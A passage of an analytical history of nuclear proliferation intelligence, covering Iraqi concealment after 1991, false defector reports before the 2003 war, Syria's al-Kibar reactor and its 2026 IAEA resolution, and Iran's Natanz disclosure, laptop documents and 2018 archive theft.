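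In these talks, Iraqi officials told the IAEA about the crash program of 1990, an attempt to build a bomb from safeguarded reactor fuel. The agency's director general reported this in a *Note by the Secretary-General* (December 1995). Pauly (2025), in *Sanctions with Inspectors*, credits Kamel with the revelation. But UNSCOM's *Note for the File* (1995), a record of Kamel's interview on 22 August, shows that Iraq had already told the IAEA and that Kamel denied the story. He said Iraq had decided to use the French uranium but never had the centrifuges ready. He may have given American intelligence a different account. His defection mattered more here than his testimony, because Iraqi officials disclosed the program for fear that he would reveal it.

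Kamel confirmed that Rashidiya had been the center of the centrifuge work. Iraq had admitted having centrifuges but insisted it had developed them at Tuwaitha. According to Obeidi, his staff had stripped and rebuilt the Rashidiya laboratory so that inspectors would find no trace of uranium.

On 20 August, as UNSCOM's chairman Rolf Ekéus was leaving Baghdad, an Iraqi general suggested he stop at a farm that had belonged to Kamel. In a locked chicken house, inspectors found boxes of papers, microfiches and computer disks. UNSCOM's October report, in the United Nations' *Note by the Secretary-General* (1995), put the total at well over half a million pages, most of them about the nuclear program. Iraq had claimed for years that it destroyed all such records in 1991, but it now admitted that its security services had collected the important ones in the summer of that year.

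The hiding place was probably staged. Kamel said the story that he had kept documents at his farm was a joke, and Obeidi wrote that officials gathered the papers after Kamel defected and drove them there. The papers were genuine, however. They and other material Iraq released after Kamel left revealed much more about the centrifuges and the bomb's explosive package, according to IAEA findings reproduced by FAS. But UNSCOM noticed that the archives of the defense ministry and of Kamel's military-industry organization were missing.

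Kamel also told his interviewers that Iraq had destroyed its weapons. He said it had never had a nuclear weapon and was no longer working on one, though it had kept blueprints, computer disks and two missile launchers. President George W. Bush referred to Kamel's defection in an October 2002 speech on the Iraqi threat, as did Secretary of State Colin Powell at the UN in February 2003. Neither mentioned his statement that Iraq had destroyed its weapons. Democracy Now! reported that the statement became public when *Newsweek* obtained the interview record.

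Analysts had some reason to doubt Kamel, who had organized the concealment and wrongly denied the crash program in the same interview. Even so, they should have checked his claim rather than omitting it. By then nobody could question him again, because he had returned to Iraq in February 1996 and been killed by Saddam's men.

### Why Iraq could not prove that it had disarmed

In the summer of 1991, Iraq secretly destroyed most of its undeclared chemical and biological weapons and missiles, although Resolution 687 required it to do this under UN supervision. Iraqi officials later explained that they had feared an attack if they revealed weapons that nobody knew about. They burned, blew up or buried the weapons and kept few records that they could later show inspectors, who therefore could not establish how many Iraq had once had.

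Iraq also inflated the number of missiles it had destroyed to conceal that it was building its own missile engines. In 1992 it claimed to have destroyed 89 missiles on its own, but the real number was 83. When UNSCOM discovered this in 1995, it had to re-examine everything else Iraq said it had destroyed.

Inspectors' knowledge of the nuclear work had similar gaps. Iraq had demolished its chemical enrichment laboratory so thoroughly that they could not tell how far the research had gone. The IAEA's *Photo Gallery 2, Inspection Findings 1991-1998* shows equipment that Iraq had melted into ingots. Davis and Kay also noticed in 1992 that the centrifuges Iraq had surrendered were much cruder than the materials it had imported, and they worried that it had another centrifuge facility. Iraq was concealing the role of Rashidiya, a laboratory, but it had no secret production plant.

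Fissile material was easier to account for. The IAEA had records of Iraq's reactor fuel from before the war, and the last of it left the country in 1994. By October 1997, the IAEA and UNSCOM had jointly carried out more than 40 inspections of sites with the equipment or skills for nuclear work, and had found no sign of prohibited activity, according to the IAEA report in United Nations (1997). The remaining questions mostly concerned missing documents and centrifuge parts. Inspections could not fully settle these questions, because a few boxes of papers or parts can be hidden almost anywhere.

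### The cheater's dilemma

*Cheater's Dilemma* (Braut-Hegghammer 2020) argues that Iraq's leaders faced continued sanctions whether they admitted to more past cheating or kept denying it. Admissions gave other governments new reasons to keep the sanctions, and denials left the suspicion in place.

In spring 1995, for example, inspectors confronted Iraq with evidence of a biological weapons program. Tariq Aziz, the deputy prime minister, wanted to admit it. Kamel objected that Iraq had disguised the biological program in its chemical declarations, so a confession would reopen every file. As a compromise, Iraq admitted in July that it had produced biological agents but denied putting them into weapons. In August, after Kamel defected, it admitted filling 166 bombs and 25 missile warheads with them. This was closer to the truth, but it also showed that Iraq's previous "full" disclosure was false.

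In October 1991 the CIA concluded that Iraq was resisting mainly to preserve its future options, not because it feared revealing past offenses. This was reasonable at the time, since Obeidi recalled that Saddam had ordered the centrifuge program to resume soon after the war. But by 1993 Obeidi had come to see the deception as mostly a reaction to foreign pressure. Braut-Hegghammer finds that the CIA's view did not change as Iraq cooperated more. In a 2004 review quoted by Pauly, the CIA acknowledged that Iraq's main concealment operations had ended in 1995, and that the disclosures of that year had nevertheless strengthened Iraq's reputation as a skilled deceiver.

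Saddam also could not make his own officials obey. Braut-Hegghammer describes ministers who spent hours pleading with their staff to cooperate, and scientists who kept centrifuge designs in their gardens, hoping to profit from them or waiting for the regime to fall. Some senior officials did not believe Saddam when he said Iraq had no weapons left.

Pauly thinks this account puts too much of the blame on Iraqi mismanagement. He argues that Iraq had little reason to confess because the United States never made a credible promise to lift the sanctions in return. In 1997 Secretary of State Madeleine Albright said that disarmament alone would not be enough to lift them, and the following year Congress made it American policy to remove Saddam. This explains well why Iraq stopped cooperating in 1998, but it is a weaker explanation of Iraq's first false declarations, which came within weeks of the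 ceasefire, before Iraq had tested whether honesty would get the sanctions lifted.

Another theory is that Saddam wanted Iran to think he was still armed. UN inspectors suggested something like this as early as 1992, and American investigators reached a similar conclusion after the 2003 invasion. Pauly found no new support for the theory in the Iraqi records. Saddam could have worried about Iran while still wanting the sanctions lifted, so the theory may explain some of his ambiguity. But it is not needed to explain why he hid past offenses.

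### False human sources and the 2003 war

UNSCOM and IAEA weapons inspectors left Iraq in December 1998, just before American and British airstrikes, and weapons inspections did not resume for almost four years. Foreign governments came to rely more on defectors and exiles, and had fewer ways to check these sources' claims.

Doubtful reports had appeared even while inspectors were in the country. In April 1995 the IAEA received a faxed page, supposedly from a secret Iraqi committee. Kamel pointed out its errors, and the IAEA official interviewing him agreed that it was a forgery. Other reports exaggerated a real program. The U.S. Naval Institute's *World Naval Developments* (1996) relayed defectors' claims that in January 1991 Iraq had been within three months of exploding a nuclear device. Iraq had a crash program by then, but it was months behind schedule.

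Khidhir Hamza, who had worked in the weapons program before leaving Iraq in 1994, became one of the best-known witnesses. In July 2002 he told the US Senate that Iraq had more than ten tons of uranium and one ton of slightly enriched uranium, and could make enough material for three weapons by 2005. He attributed the uranium figures to German intelligence. Iraq did have natural and low-enriched uranium, but it was at Tuwaitha under IAEA seal, and Iraq had no plant that could enrich it further. Hamza knew the old program firsthand, but after eight years away he could not have seen whether a new one existed.

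The most damaging fabrication concerned biological weapons. An Iraqi asylum seeker in Germany, code-named "Curveball", told German intelligence that he had helped build mobile laboratories for making biological agents. The Germans shared his reports with the United States but did not let CIA officers question him until 2004. Satellite images showed a wall where he said trucks drove in and out of a building. Analysts explained this away, partly because they assumed Iraq was deceiving them. Powell presented the laboratories to the Security Council as fact in February 2003. In 2011 Curveball admitted he had invented the story.

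The engineer who defected in 1991 told analysts something they did not expect, and inspectors confirmed it. Curveball told them what they already believed, so they held him to a lower standard. But bad information was probably not the main cause of the war. *Threat Inflation and the Failure of the Marketplace of Ideas* (Kaufmann 2004) argues that senior American officials had wanted to remove Saddam since early 2001 and greatly exaggerated the case for doing so.

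Inspectors returned in November 2002. On 7 March 2003 the IAEA's director general, Mohamed ElBaradei, told the Security Council that after 218 inspections at 141 sites his agency had found no plausible sign of a revived nuclear program. He also said that documents describing an Iraqi uranium purchase from Niger were not authentic. The United States and its allies invaded less than two weeks later.

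The Iraq Survey Group, the American-led team that searched the country after the invasion, concluded in 2004 that Saddam had ended the nuclear program in 1991. It found no concerted effort to restart the program and judged that Iraq's ability to do so had steadily declined. American officials had cited imported aluminum tubes as evidence of new centrifuges, but the group concluded that the tubes were probably for artillery rockets. In 2003 Obeidi handed over centrifuge parts and drawings that he had buried in his garden, and the group found no sign that anyone had used them since 1991. The group also believed that Saddam hoped to rebuild some nuclear capability once sanctions ended.

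### The inspection reform of 1997

During the 1980s, IAEA inspectors regularly visited the reactors at Tuwaitha while Iraqi scientists built calutrons in other buildings on the same site. Without telling the IAEA, Iraq also irradiated fuel in its Soviet-built reactor and separated about three grams of plutonium from it. The amount was tiny, but the episode showed that a state could cheat at a site inspectors knew well.

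In May 1997 the IAEA's board approved the Model Additional Protocol, which a state can add to its safeguards agreement. The state must then declare things such as uranium mines, certain research and the manufacture of centrifuge parts and electromagnetic separators, as well as its nuclear material. Inspectors can visit any building on a nuclear site, normally with 24 hours' notice, or two hours if they are already there for another inspection. They can also request access to other locations to take environmental samples.

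Under these rules, Iraq would have had trouble keeping its early calutron work at Tuwaitha. Tarmiya would have been harder to detect, because Iraq could have left it out of its declaration and inspectors would still have needed a tip to look there. A government planning a secret plant can also decline to sign the protocol.

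## Syria, 2001–2026: the reactor at al-Kibar

Syria had not accepted the 1997 protocol when it began building a reactor near al-Kibar, in its eastern desert, around 2001. Its older safeguards agreement still required it to tell the IAEA as soon as it decided to build a nuclear plant, according to the U.S. State Department's *Syria's clandestine nuclear program* (2008), a cable to American embassies. Syria reported nothing, and the IAEA had no information about the reactor until after Israel bombed it in September 2007.

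### A reactor suited to making plutonium

Much of the public evidence comes from an April 2008 press briefing, the U.S. government's *Background Briefing with Senior U.S. Officials on Syria's Covert Nuclear Reactor* (2008). The officials said Syria had been building a gas-cooled, graphite-moderated reactor, in which graphite slows the neutrons and carbon dioxide carries away the heat. This type runs on natural uranium, so it needs no enrichment plant, and that fuel is much better suited to making plutonium than Osirak's was.

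The officials said only North Korea had built such reactors in the previous 35 years. They showed the top of the Syrian reactor vessel next to that of the reactor at Yongbyon, which had produced the plutonium for North Korea's bombs. The tubes for fuel and control rods were arranged in a similar pattern. Al-Kibar had no power lines or switching equipment for supplying electricity, and the officials thought Syria's existing facilities were better suited to research.

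Michael Hayden, the CIA director, estimated that the reactor would have made enough plutonium for one or two weapons a year, about as much as Yongbyon. Lewis objected in *Hayden Sticks to Al Kibar Size Estimate*, a post on the blog Arms Control Wonk, that the CIA put Yongbyon's output at only about 6 kilograms a year. The IAEA's significant quantity of plutonium is 8 kilograms, so one weapon a year is the safer estimate. Lewis and several other independent analysts also suspected from the photographs that the Syrian reactor was smaller than Yongbyon, its model (*Just How Big Was Al Kibar Again?*, Arms Control Wonk, 2008).

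### A disguised building without defenses

The Syrians built the reactor in a remote canyon, where the terrain and an earth mound blocked the view from the ground. Once the main hall was finished, they added thin outer walls and a light roof, which hid an outline much like Yongbyon's. According to *Extensive Camouflage Dupes Experts* (2008), Albright and his colleague Paul Brannan studied the site that year and found that engineers had gone to "astonishing lengths" to hide the cooling, ventilation and power lines that usually reveal a reactor.

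The disguise misled outside experts as well as governments. Before the briefing, Lewis had argued that if the building was a reactor, it could not be close to completion, because it had no ventilation stack. He admitted his mistake in Arms Control Wonk (2008) after Albright and Brannan explained that Syria had concealed the ventilation system. The reactor did not need a cooling tower, because it could discharge its hot water into the Euphrates.

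Satellite images showed no fence or other perimeter protection at al-Kibar, according to *Water supply to the Syrian bombed site* (2015), a paper from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI). President Bashar al-Assad said the site had no air defenses. Missile batteries around a lone building in the desert would have suggested to analysts that the building was important. Leaving them out made the site look ordinary, but it also meant the reactor had no local protection if the secret got out. The reactor stood above ground, and Syria had no known second reactor that could replace it.

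Assad later cited the lack of anti-aircraft guns as evidence of innocence, telling a Qatari newspaper that Syria would hardly have left a nuclear site undefended in the open desert (Associated Press, 2008). But Syria was relying instead on nobody knowing what the building was. Guns might not have saved it anyway, since Israel jammed Syria's air-defense system on the night of the attack.

### How American and Israeli intelligence identified the reactor

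American agencies knew of contacts between North Korean nuclear specialists and senior Syrian officials long before they noticed the building at al-Kibar. They collected information on the contacts from 2001 and, after rereading older reports, traced them back to about 1997. By 2003 they judged from who was involved that the cooperation was probably nuclear, but they did not know what the project was or where to look for it.

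In 2005 they received indications of a joint project in the Deir ez-Zor region of eastern Syria. Analysts searched satellite images of the area and found a large, unidentified building near the Euphrates. Its outer walls were already up, and the only good images showed a finished exterior. In the autumn of 2006 the United States listed the building as an "enigmatic site", according to the State Department cable.

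Israel was searching too. *The Destruction of Al-Kibar* (Oleson, 2019) dates Israel's initial concerns to December 2003, the month Libya gave up its secret weapons programs. In April 2007 Meir Dagan, the head of Israel's foreign intelligence service, Mossad, went to the White House and told Stephen Hadley, the national security adviser, that Syria had nearly finished a reactor (Brookings, *Lessons of the Syrian Reactor*, 2013).

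The decisive evidence that spring was a set of several dozen handheld photographs of the building's interior and exterior. They were taken at different times, some before the outer walls went up. American analysts compared the windows, doors, wall holes and a ventilation duct in the photographs with the satellite images and concluded that they showed the same building.

When a reporter at the briefing asked whether another country's intelligence service had supplied the photographs, an official would say only that the United States had "acquired" them. Israel is the likely source. According to the State Department cable, Israeli officials provided conclusive intelligence in the spring of 2007, and Hayden later credited a "foreign partner" with first identifying the building as a reactor. It is less clear how Israel got the photographs. Journalists have reported that Mossad copied them from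 a Syrian official's computer, but their accounts differ on whether this happened in London or Vienna.

In a September 2008 speech, reprinted in Arms Control Wonk's *Hayden on Al Kibar* (2008), Hayden argued that the CIA would soon have recognized the reactor without the partner's report, because in spring 2007 Syria began laying pipes to the river for a massive cooling system. This is plausible but easy to say in hindsight. Analysts had already been looking at the building for months without understanding it, and a power station or water treatment plant could also need large pipes. Syria finished the pipeline and pump house in early August, and American analysts thought the reactor could start at any time after that, though probably only after weeks or months of testing. If the CIA had needed the pipes to identify the reactor, it might have had very little time left before the reactor could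 start.

Lewis wondered in his comments on the speech whether Syria had given away its secret by taking help from North Korea that it might have found less conspicuously elsewhere. The sequence of events supports this idea. The building's disguise held up for years, but the North Korean visitors gave analysts a reason to search that part of the desert.

### High confidence in a reactor, low confidence in a weapons program

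The intelligence officials said they had given President George W. Bush four judgments, which rested on very different amounts of evidence.

| Judgment | Confidence at the time of the strike |
|---|---|
| The building was a nuclear reactor | High |
| Syria and North Korea were cooperating on nuclear work | High |
| North Korea was helping to build this reactor | Medium, raised after the strike |
| The reactor was meant to supply a nuclear weapons program | Low |

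Although the officials rated their confidence in the fourth judgment "low," they told Bush that they believed it, because they could think of no other reason for Syria to accept the expense and political risk. But they had found no other part of a weapons program, and they knew of no reprocessing plant near al-Kibar that could separate the plutonium. Crail pointed out in *U.S. Shares Information on NK-Syrian Nuclear Ties* that they had not identified a source of fuel for the reactor either.

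Analysts also considered whether North Korea might be building the reactor for itself, to replace the one it had promised to shut down at Yongbyon. They decided that the reactor was for Syria and that North Korea was helping for cash.

The weak fourth judgment mattered a great deal in Washington. Israel bombed the reactor only after failing to persuade the Bush administration to do it, according to Arab News, which cites Bush's memoir. Bush wrote that he could not justify attacking a sovereign state unless his intelligence agencies said it had a weapons program. His administration preferred to combine diplomacy with a threat of force to get the reactor dismantled or permanently disabled.

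The Brookings article blames the Iraq war, saying it had left the intelligence agencies unwilling to cooperate in another major military operation based mainly on intelligence. That seems too strong, since the agencies told Bush what they thought the reactor was for. But they did refuse to overstate their evidence, and after Iraq a president would have found it very hard to go to war on a low-confidence judgment.

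Israel did not need the fourth judgment to justify an attack. It regarded a Syrian nuclear capability as a threat to its existence, and under the Begin Doctrine a hostile neighbor's reactor could be reason enough to strike. It also had little time, because bombing the reactor once it was running could spread radioactive material. Better evidence about weapons might have taken years to appear, since Syria would have no plutonium to separate until the reactor had run for some time. Israel decided alone, without asking for American consent.

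### The strike and the clean-up

Four F-15s and four F-16s took off from Israel just before midnight on 5 September 2007. According to Oleson, they flew north along the Mediterranean coast, then east along the border between Syria and Turkey. Shortly before 1 a.m. they dropped 17 tons of explosives on the building, and the reactor hall collapsed. Syria had not yet loaded fuel into the reactor.

Israel publicly announced and defended the Osirak raid, but it did not officially acknowledge the al-Kibar strike until 2018. The United States also kept quiet for more than seven months because it feared that publicity would pressure Syria to retaliate. Syria protested the violation of its airspace but said little else. Assad maintained that the target was an unused military building, which gave him less reason to retaliate.

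In mid-September Syrian crews began removing equipment, often at night or under tarpaulins. On 10 October they blew up what was left of the building. The blast exposed its heavily reinforced concrete parts, including the reactor vessel and the shielded rooms for the heat exchangers. American analysts found that these matched a computer model they had made from the photographs. By late October Syria had buried the remains, and it later put up a metal building on top.

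The clean-up therefore gave foreign intelligence services more evidence but left inspectors with much less. Mohamed ElBaradei, then head of the IAEA, criticized the United States for withholding its information until April 2008 and Israel for bombing before his agency could investigate. If the two governments had gone to the IAEA in the spring of 2007, inspectors could have demanded access to a nearly complete reactor. But Syria would also have learned that the reactor had been discovered, and could have added defenses or rushed it into operation.

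### Uranium particles and the skeptics

Syria allowed IAEA inspectors to visit al-Kibar once, on 23 June 2008. Their samples contained a significant number of particles of chemically processed natural uranium, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's summary *Al-Kibar (Nuclear)*. Syria suggested that the particles came from Israeli munitions, but in February 2009 the IAEA concluded from their characteristics that this was unlikely. Syria refused to let inspectors visit three other locations that were allegedly connected with the reactor.

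The IAEA also asked about Syria's efforts to buy large quantities of graphite and barite, a mineral used in concrete that shields against radiation. Syria said both were for civilian, non-nuclear purposes. The IAEA (2010) replied that they could also be used to build a reactor, and that Syria's explanation of the barite conflicted with other information. In May 2011 it concluded that the building was "very likely" a reactor, citing its size and layout, the water pumping facilities and the uranium. In June its Board of Governors found Syria in non-compliance and reported it to the UN Security Council.

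Skeptics had reasonable grounds for doubt at first. ElBaradei and Joseph Cirincione, an American nonproliferation expert, both questioned the early reports. The claims came from leaks by American and Israeli officials, and Syria could point out that the United States had been wrong about Iraqi weapons. Nobody had located a reprocessing plant or any fuel. American officials had also said that work after the strike on a pipeline between al-Kibar and a desert water treatment plant was part of the cover-up, but the SIPRI paper identified traces of such a pipeline in images from 2004.

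A link to a water plant would not explain the photographs, however, or the concrete structures that the demolition exposed. After the 2008 briefing, Lewis still questioned the reactor's size and the extent of North Korea's role, but he no longer doubted that it was a reactor. The evidence was also much better than Curveball's story, because analysts could match the photographs to the building in detail and tested other explanations before accepting that it was a reactor.

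### What Syria showed inspectors after Assad's fall

In 2024, while Assad was still in power, the IAEA took samples at the three related locations. Arms Control Today (2025) reports that samples from one location contained more particles of processed uranium, some of which were consistent with converting uranium ore concentrate to uranium oxide. Rebels overthrew Assad in December 2024, and in June 2025 the new president, Ahmad al-Sharaa, promised inspectors unrestricted access.

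On 17 July 2026, Syria notified the IAEA of nuclear material at a site the agency had not known about. Rafael Grossi, the IAEA's director general, visited the site in August (Davenport 2026, *Syria Declares Newly Discovered Nuclear Materials to IAEA*). Grossi said the material was so well hidden that inspectors had to tear down walls and squeeze through narrow passages to reach it (Liechtenstein 2026, *Assad-era Syrian reactor was configured for nuclear weapons, IAEA chief says*).

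Inspectors found about 73 metric tons of natural uranium metal. According to *Syria site infrastructure 'consistent with nuclear reactor'* (Zappei, 2026), 55 tons were fuel rods and the rest was scrap and waste. Excavation at al-Kibar had meanwhile uncovered cooling equipment consistent with a reactor. According to *IAEA reports progress in Syria investigation, none in Iran* (Murphy, 2026), the IAEA also established that Syria had made the fuel in its own plant and should have declared the plant, the reactor and the fuel store.

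These discoveries answer the old question about the missing fuel. Because the Yongbyon reactor holds about 50 tons of uranium, the discoveries also suggest that the al-Kibar reactor was close to it in size, as Hayden had maintained.

The IAEA's report connected one of the three related locations with "planned reprocessing activities", according to the Associated Press' *U.N. report finds Syria was building a nuclear reactor in Deir el-Zour* (2026). This bears on the low-confidence judgment of 2007, since it makes it more likely that Syria intended to separate plutonium, but the IAEA has not reported any work on a bomb. Grossi called the reactor very efficient at producing material for weapons and added that "intentions cannot be judged".

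Robert Kelley, a former director of IAEA inspections, still sees no evidence of a Syrian weapons program. He told Zappei (2026), in *Syria no longer under UN nuclear watchdog probe*, that the plutonium may have been meant for North Korea, possibly to sell to someone else. The CIA had rejected a similar idea in 2007. The fuel plant is consistent with both a Syrian weapons program and Kelley's explanation, since the reactor would have needed fuel either way.

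On 9 September 2026 the IAEA's board ended the 2011 non-compliance finding by consensus. Albright's research group, the Institute for Science and International Security, said the IAEA's report did not explain the full extent of the reprocessing project or of North Korea's help. Grossi said nobody had asked him to investigate the North Korean connection further (Zappei and Colborne, 2026, *Secret Assad-era Syrian nuclear reactor was almost complete*).

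Israel may not have known where the fuel was when it bombed the reactor. When a reporter asked in 2008 where Syria would have got its uranium, American officials had nothing they could share. Inspectors did not see the fuel rods until almost 19 years after the strike. The fuel's location turned out not to matter much, because the rods could not produce plutonium without a reactor.

No public evidence shows that Syria tried to build another reactor after the strike. It had depended on North Korea for the first one, whereas Iraq had enough scientists of its own to start again by a different route after Osirak. Syria also had less time, because its civil war began in 2011. The Islamic State group held the area around al-Kibar for part of the war. The lack of a second attempt may therefore owe as much to the war as to the strike.

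## Iran, 2002–2018: dissidents, a laptop and a stolen archive

While Syria hid one reactor and the plants that served it, Iran hid an enrichment plant, a heavy-water plant, two decades of laboratory experiments and, according to the IAEA, an organized effort to develop a bomb. Outsiders learned of these at different times and from very different sources. Iran says it has never sought nuclear weapons.

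### The announcement of August 2002

On 14 August 2002 the National Council of Resistance of Iran (NCRI), an exile organization, held a press conference in Washington about two secret nuclear sites. The council's main member is the People's Mojahedin (MEK), an opposition group that the United States then listed as terrorist. Alireza Jafarzadeh, the council's American representative, said two construction firms had been working near Natanz for two years, under cover of a project to hold back the desert (*Remarks by Alireza Jafarzadeh on New Information on Top Secret Projects*, 2002). He also described a heavy-water project at Arak and gave the names, directors and street addresses of the front companies involved.

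Jafarzadeh correctly identified both locations and the purpose of the Arak plant, but his statement did not mention centrifuges or enrichment. Al Bawaba's *Opposition group* (2002) reported that the exiles had described Natanz as a nuclear fuel production plant and research laboratory, which would have been much less worrying than a plant that could enrich uranium to weapons grade. Jafarzadeh also predicted that Iran would be able to test a nuclear device within several years, and no test followed.

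American intelligence already knew about Natanz. Lewis gave the evidence in Arms Control Wonk's *NCRI Did Not Discover Natanz* (2006), relying mainly on a December 2002 article by the journalist Mark Hibbs. Hibbs reported that American analysts had suspected an enrichment plant there for about a year, based on satellite images and purchasing records. The IAEA had received the coordinates of both sites about six months before his article appeared, and some weeks before the exiles spoke. Also in December, the Institute for Science and International Security published satellite photographs of Natanz, and the institute's Corey Hinderstein became the first person to publicly identify the site as a centrifuge plant.

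It is less clear how the exiles found out. Lewis thinks someone leaked the American findings to them, while The Christian Science Monitor's *Revelations from inside Iran* reports a widespread belief that Israeli intelligence supplied the evidence. In a 2004 speech quoted in Arms Control Wonk's *More on NCRI and Iran* (2006), Hassan Rouhani, then Iran's chief nuclear negotiator, said the exiles had visited the area, taken pictures and gathered information by telephone. He added that one or two employees of Iran's atomic energy agency had been spying for other countries and had photographed the digging. These accounts are compatible, since the exiles could have combined a leak with their own reporting.

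Even if the exiles discovered nothing new, making the site public had effects. The IAEA had responded to the American tip by assigning a few people to study commercial satellite images. Rouhani traced Iran's difficulties to the outcry in the Western media that summer, which led the IAEA to start asking questions.

IAEA officials finally entered Natanz in February 2003. Some had expected to find empty buildings, and according to an American official they were "taken aback" by how advanced the plant was. From the intelligence they had received, they knew where to look and what the plant was for, but evidently not how soon it might operate.

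Hiding Natanz may not have broken the rules, because Iran was still under the old 180-day rule and accepted the stricter one only in February 2003. Iran's failure to declare certain nuclear experiments was a clearer violation. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2011) lists these experiments, some dating back to the late 1970s and early 1980s, which included enriching uranium and separating plutonium.

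When Iran prepared a full account of its past work in late 2003, it found that the IAEA already knew much of it. In *Beyond the Challenges Facing Iran and IAEA Concerning the Nuclear Dossier* (2005), Rouhani explained that China and Russia had told the IAEA about their dealings with Iran. The agency had also obtained a student's dissertation about one secret test and a journal article about another project. Iranian officials had welcomed environmental sampling because even their technicians did not fully realize that imported machines were contaminated.

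Rouhani said Iran had meant to keep the program secret for a time, "but in any case, the spies exposed it". Iran wanted secrecy, he said, because Western governments would have blocked its access to materials. He did not mention air strikes, so Natanz is weaker evidence than Iraq's secret program that fear of bombing drives states to hide their work.

### The laptop documents

In 2004 the United States obtained a large collection of files that seemed to come from inside an Iranian weapons project. American officials said the files came on a laptop from an unnamed longtime contact in Iran. That year Secretary of State Colin Powell told reporters that Iran had been working on fitting a nuclear warhead to a missile, one of the subjects the files covered. According to TIME, an Iranian exile group alleged the same day that Iran was enriching uranium at another secret site, and diplomats found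 the timing suspicious.

The IAEA learned of the files in 2005 and cautiously called them the "alleged studies". They ran to more than a thousand pages of letters, reports, slides, videos and engineering drawings, and covered three subjects:

- producing "green salt", a uranium compound that can be processed further for enrichment or into metal
- testing high explosives and detonators
- redesigning the nose of the Shahab-3 missile to hold a new payload

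Each of these alone might have had an innocent explanation, but the IAEA later saw documents connecting the uranium project to the missile project, which made a conventional warhead a much less likely explanation.

Iran called the documents forgeries. In May 2008 it gave the IAEA a 117-page response that focused on faults in their form and format, though it acknowledged that some of the people, places and organizations in them were real. Some IAEA officials also had doubts. The journalist Gareth Porter, who argued that the files were fabricated, cites interviews in which senior IAEA officials blamed a Western intelligence service. He also quotes Albright, who said in 2008 that ElBaradei's office considered the documents forgeries. The IAEA had reason to be wary, because it had exposed the false documents about Iraqi uranium purchases from Niger only two years before it learned of the laptop.

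IAEA inspectors questioned the government that had supplied the files about its forensic tests and underlying sources. They also collected other evidence, including financial records, travel records and purchasing information from more than ten countries, and interviewed people who had been involved, including a leading member of Khan's network. In November 2011 the agency judged the information to be "overall, credible". It reported that Iran had run a structured program of weapons-related work, called the Amad Plan, under a scientist named Mohsen Fakhrizadeh, and that senior officials had abruptly halted it in late 2003 but some activities had continued.

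The ten countries may not have been independent sources, because intelligence services share what they have. Evidence that inspectors gathered themselves is more persuasive, and the IAEA's *Final Assessment on Past and Present Outstanding Issues regarding Iran's Nuclear Programme* (2015) contained more of it. The laptop files named workshops that had made parts for the missile project. Inspectors visited two of them in October 2015 and found that their features and equipment matched the descriptions. The match did not prove what the parts were for, because a forger who knew Iranian industry well could have named real workshops.

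The IAEA's dispute with Iran over Parchin, a military complex near Tehran, shows how much evidence inspectors can lose during a long delay. Other governments had reported that Iran installed a large steel chamber there in 2000 for explosive tests. In February 2012, the IAEA asked to see the building said to house the chamber. Over the next few years, satellite images showed Iran demolishing five nearby structures, scraping the ground and refurbishing the building.

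When inspectors entered the building in September 2015, they found no chamber. Iran said the building had always stored chemicals for making explosives, but the samples contained none of the compounds that such storage should have left. New satellite images also supported the earlier reports of a large cylinder at the site in 2000. The IAEA could therefore reject Iran's explanation, but it could not show directly what had happened inside.

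Some of the IAEA's other findings gave skeptics grounds for doubt. The agency judged the green salt process technically flawed and worse than what Iran's declared program already had, which is odd for a serious weapons project. It also downgraded one piece of evidence about neutron sources. Overall, it concluded that Iran had made a coordinated effort before the end of 2003 and had done some computer modeling of a nuclear device as late as 2009, but that the work had not gone beyond feasibility studies and acquiring some relevant skills. Iran still denied that the Amad Plan had existed.

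US intelligence agencies had reached a similar view from different evidence. Their November 2007 estimate said Iran had stopped its weapons program in the fall of 2003. Porter reports that analysts changed their earlier view after the CIA unexpectedly obtained personal communications among suspected weapons specialists.

### The archive Israel took in 2018

In early 2018 Israeli agents stole about 55,000 pages and another 55,000 files on CDs from a plain warehouse outside Tehran. Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu announced the theft on 30 April. Israeli officials estimated that the agents had taken a fifth of the archive. They told visitors that Iran had collected and indexed the papers in 2015 and 2016, as it was concluding a nuclear agreement with the United States and other powers.

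Israel gave full copies of the archive to the IAEA, the United States, Britain and France, and selected documents to journalists and researchers. *The Iran Nuclear Archive* (Arnold, Bunn and colleagues, 2019) describes a January 2019 briefing in Israel at which a group of experts from Harvard saw some original documents and received copies of others. The experts could not read Farsi, had no authentication specialist and could not tell whether the rest of the archive contained evidence in Iran's favor. They still found the archive convincing because it was so detailed and fitted so well with what was already public.

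If the documents are genuine, the Amad Plan was a budgeted project to build five nuclear weapons of about 10 kilotons each and carry out an underground test. One document indicates that a senior committee approved it. It does not name the committee's members, but at the time they included President Mohammad Khatami and Rouhani, who later said Iran had never wanted a bomb.

The archive's most important new evidence concerned how far the work had gone. Israel read it as showing that Iran had finished a weapon design by 2003 and was preparing to manufacture components. More than a dozen foreign experts had helped, whereas the IAEA had identified one. The archive also contained photographs of the Parchin chamber. Arnold and colleagues conclude that the IAEA was wrong in 2015 to say the work had stopped at feasibility studies. But Iran had hardly any centrifuges running in 2003, so it was still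 far from having the material for a bomb.

Two parts of the program had escaped notice almost entirely. One was a tunnel at Parchin where Iran planned to make uranium weapon components. Israel and the United States had known about the tunnel but had not connected it with nuclear work. The other was a separate centrifuge project under the Amad Plan, which included the site that later became the Fordow enrichment plant, according to *The Fordow Enrichment Plant, aka Al Ghadir*, by Albright, Pabian and Stricker.

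The archive confirmed that most of the work stopped in late 2003, but it also showed that officials planned for some of it to continue. They kept covert the research that had no civilian explanation and did the rest openly. The IAEA had said that the later activities were not part of a coordinated effort. The archive does not reveal what Iran intended after the mid-2000s.

It does not explain the halt either. Governments that briefed the IAEA attributed the halt to Iranian concern about security in Iraq after the American invasion. Arnold and colleagues add other possible reasons, such as the new inspections at Natanz, talks with European governments and the exposure of Khan's network. Fear of attack may have helped stop the program, but so may fear of being caught, and the timing alone is not enough to tell the two apart.

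Israeli officials said the papers also showed that Iran had sometimes known in advance what inspectors would ask. In May 2022, Israel released documents that it said Iran had stolen from the IAEA and used to prepare cover stories (Crisis Group, 2022).

### Iran's denial and the later inspections

Iran rejected the archive as a fabrication. Its UN mission said it was absurd to think Iran would leave sensitive files in "some random warehouse in Tehran". In August 2021, in his last speech as president, Rouhani acknowledged that Israel had taken documents from Iran and shown them to President Donald Trump. Iran International's *In Last Speech, Beleaguered Rouhani Admits Israel Stole Nuclear Archive* treats this as a reversal, because his ministers had ridiculed the story. But he did not say the documents were accurate, and NIAC's *Ebrahim Raisi Promises Diplomatic Plans to End Sanctions* quotes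 him as adding "whether they are lies or not".

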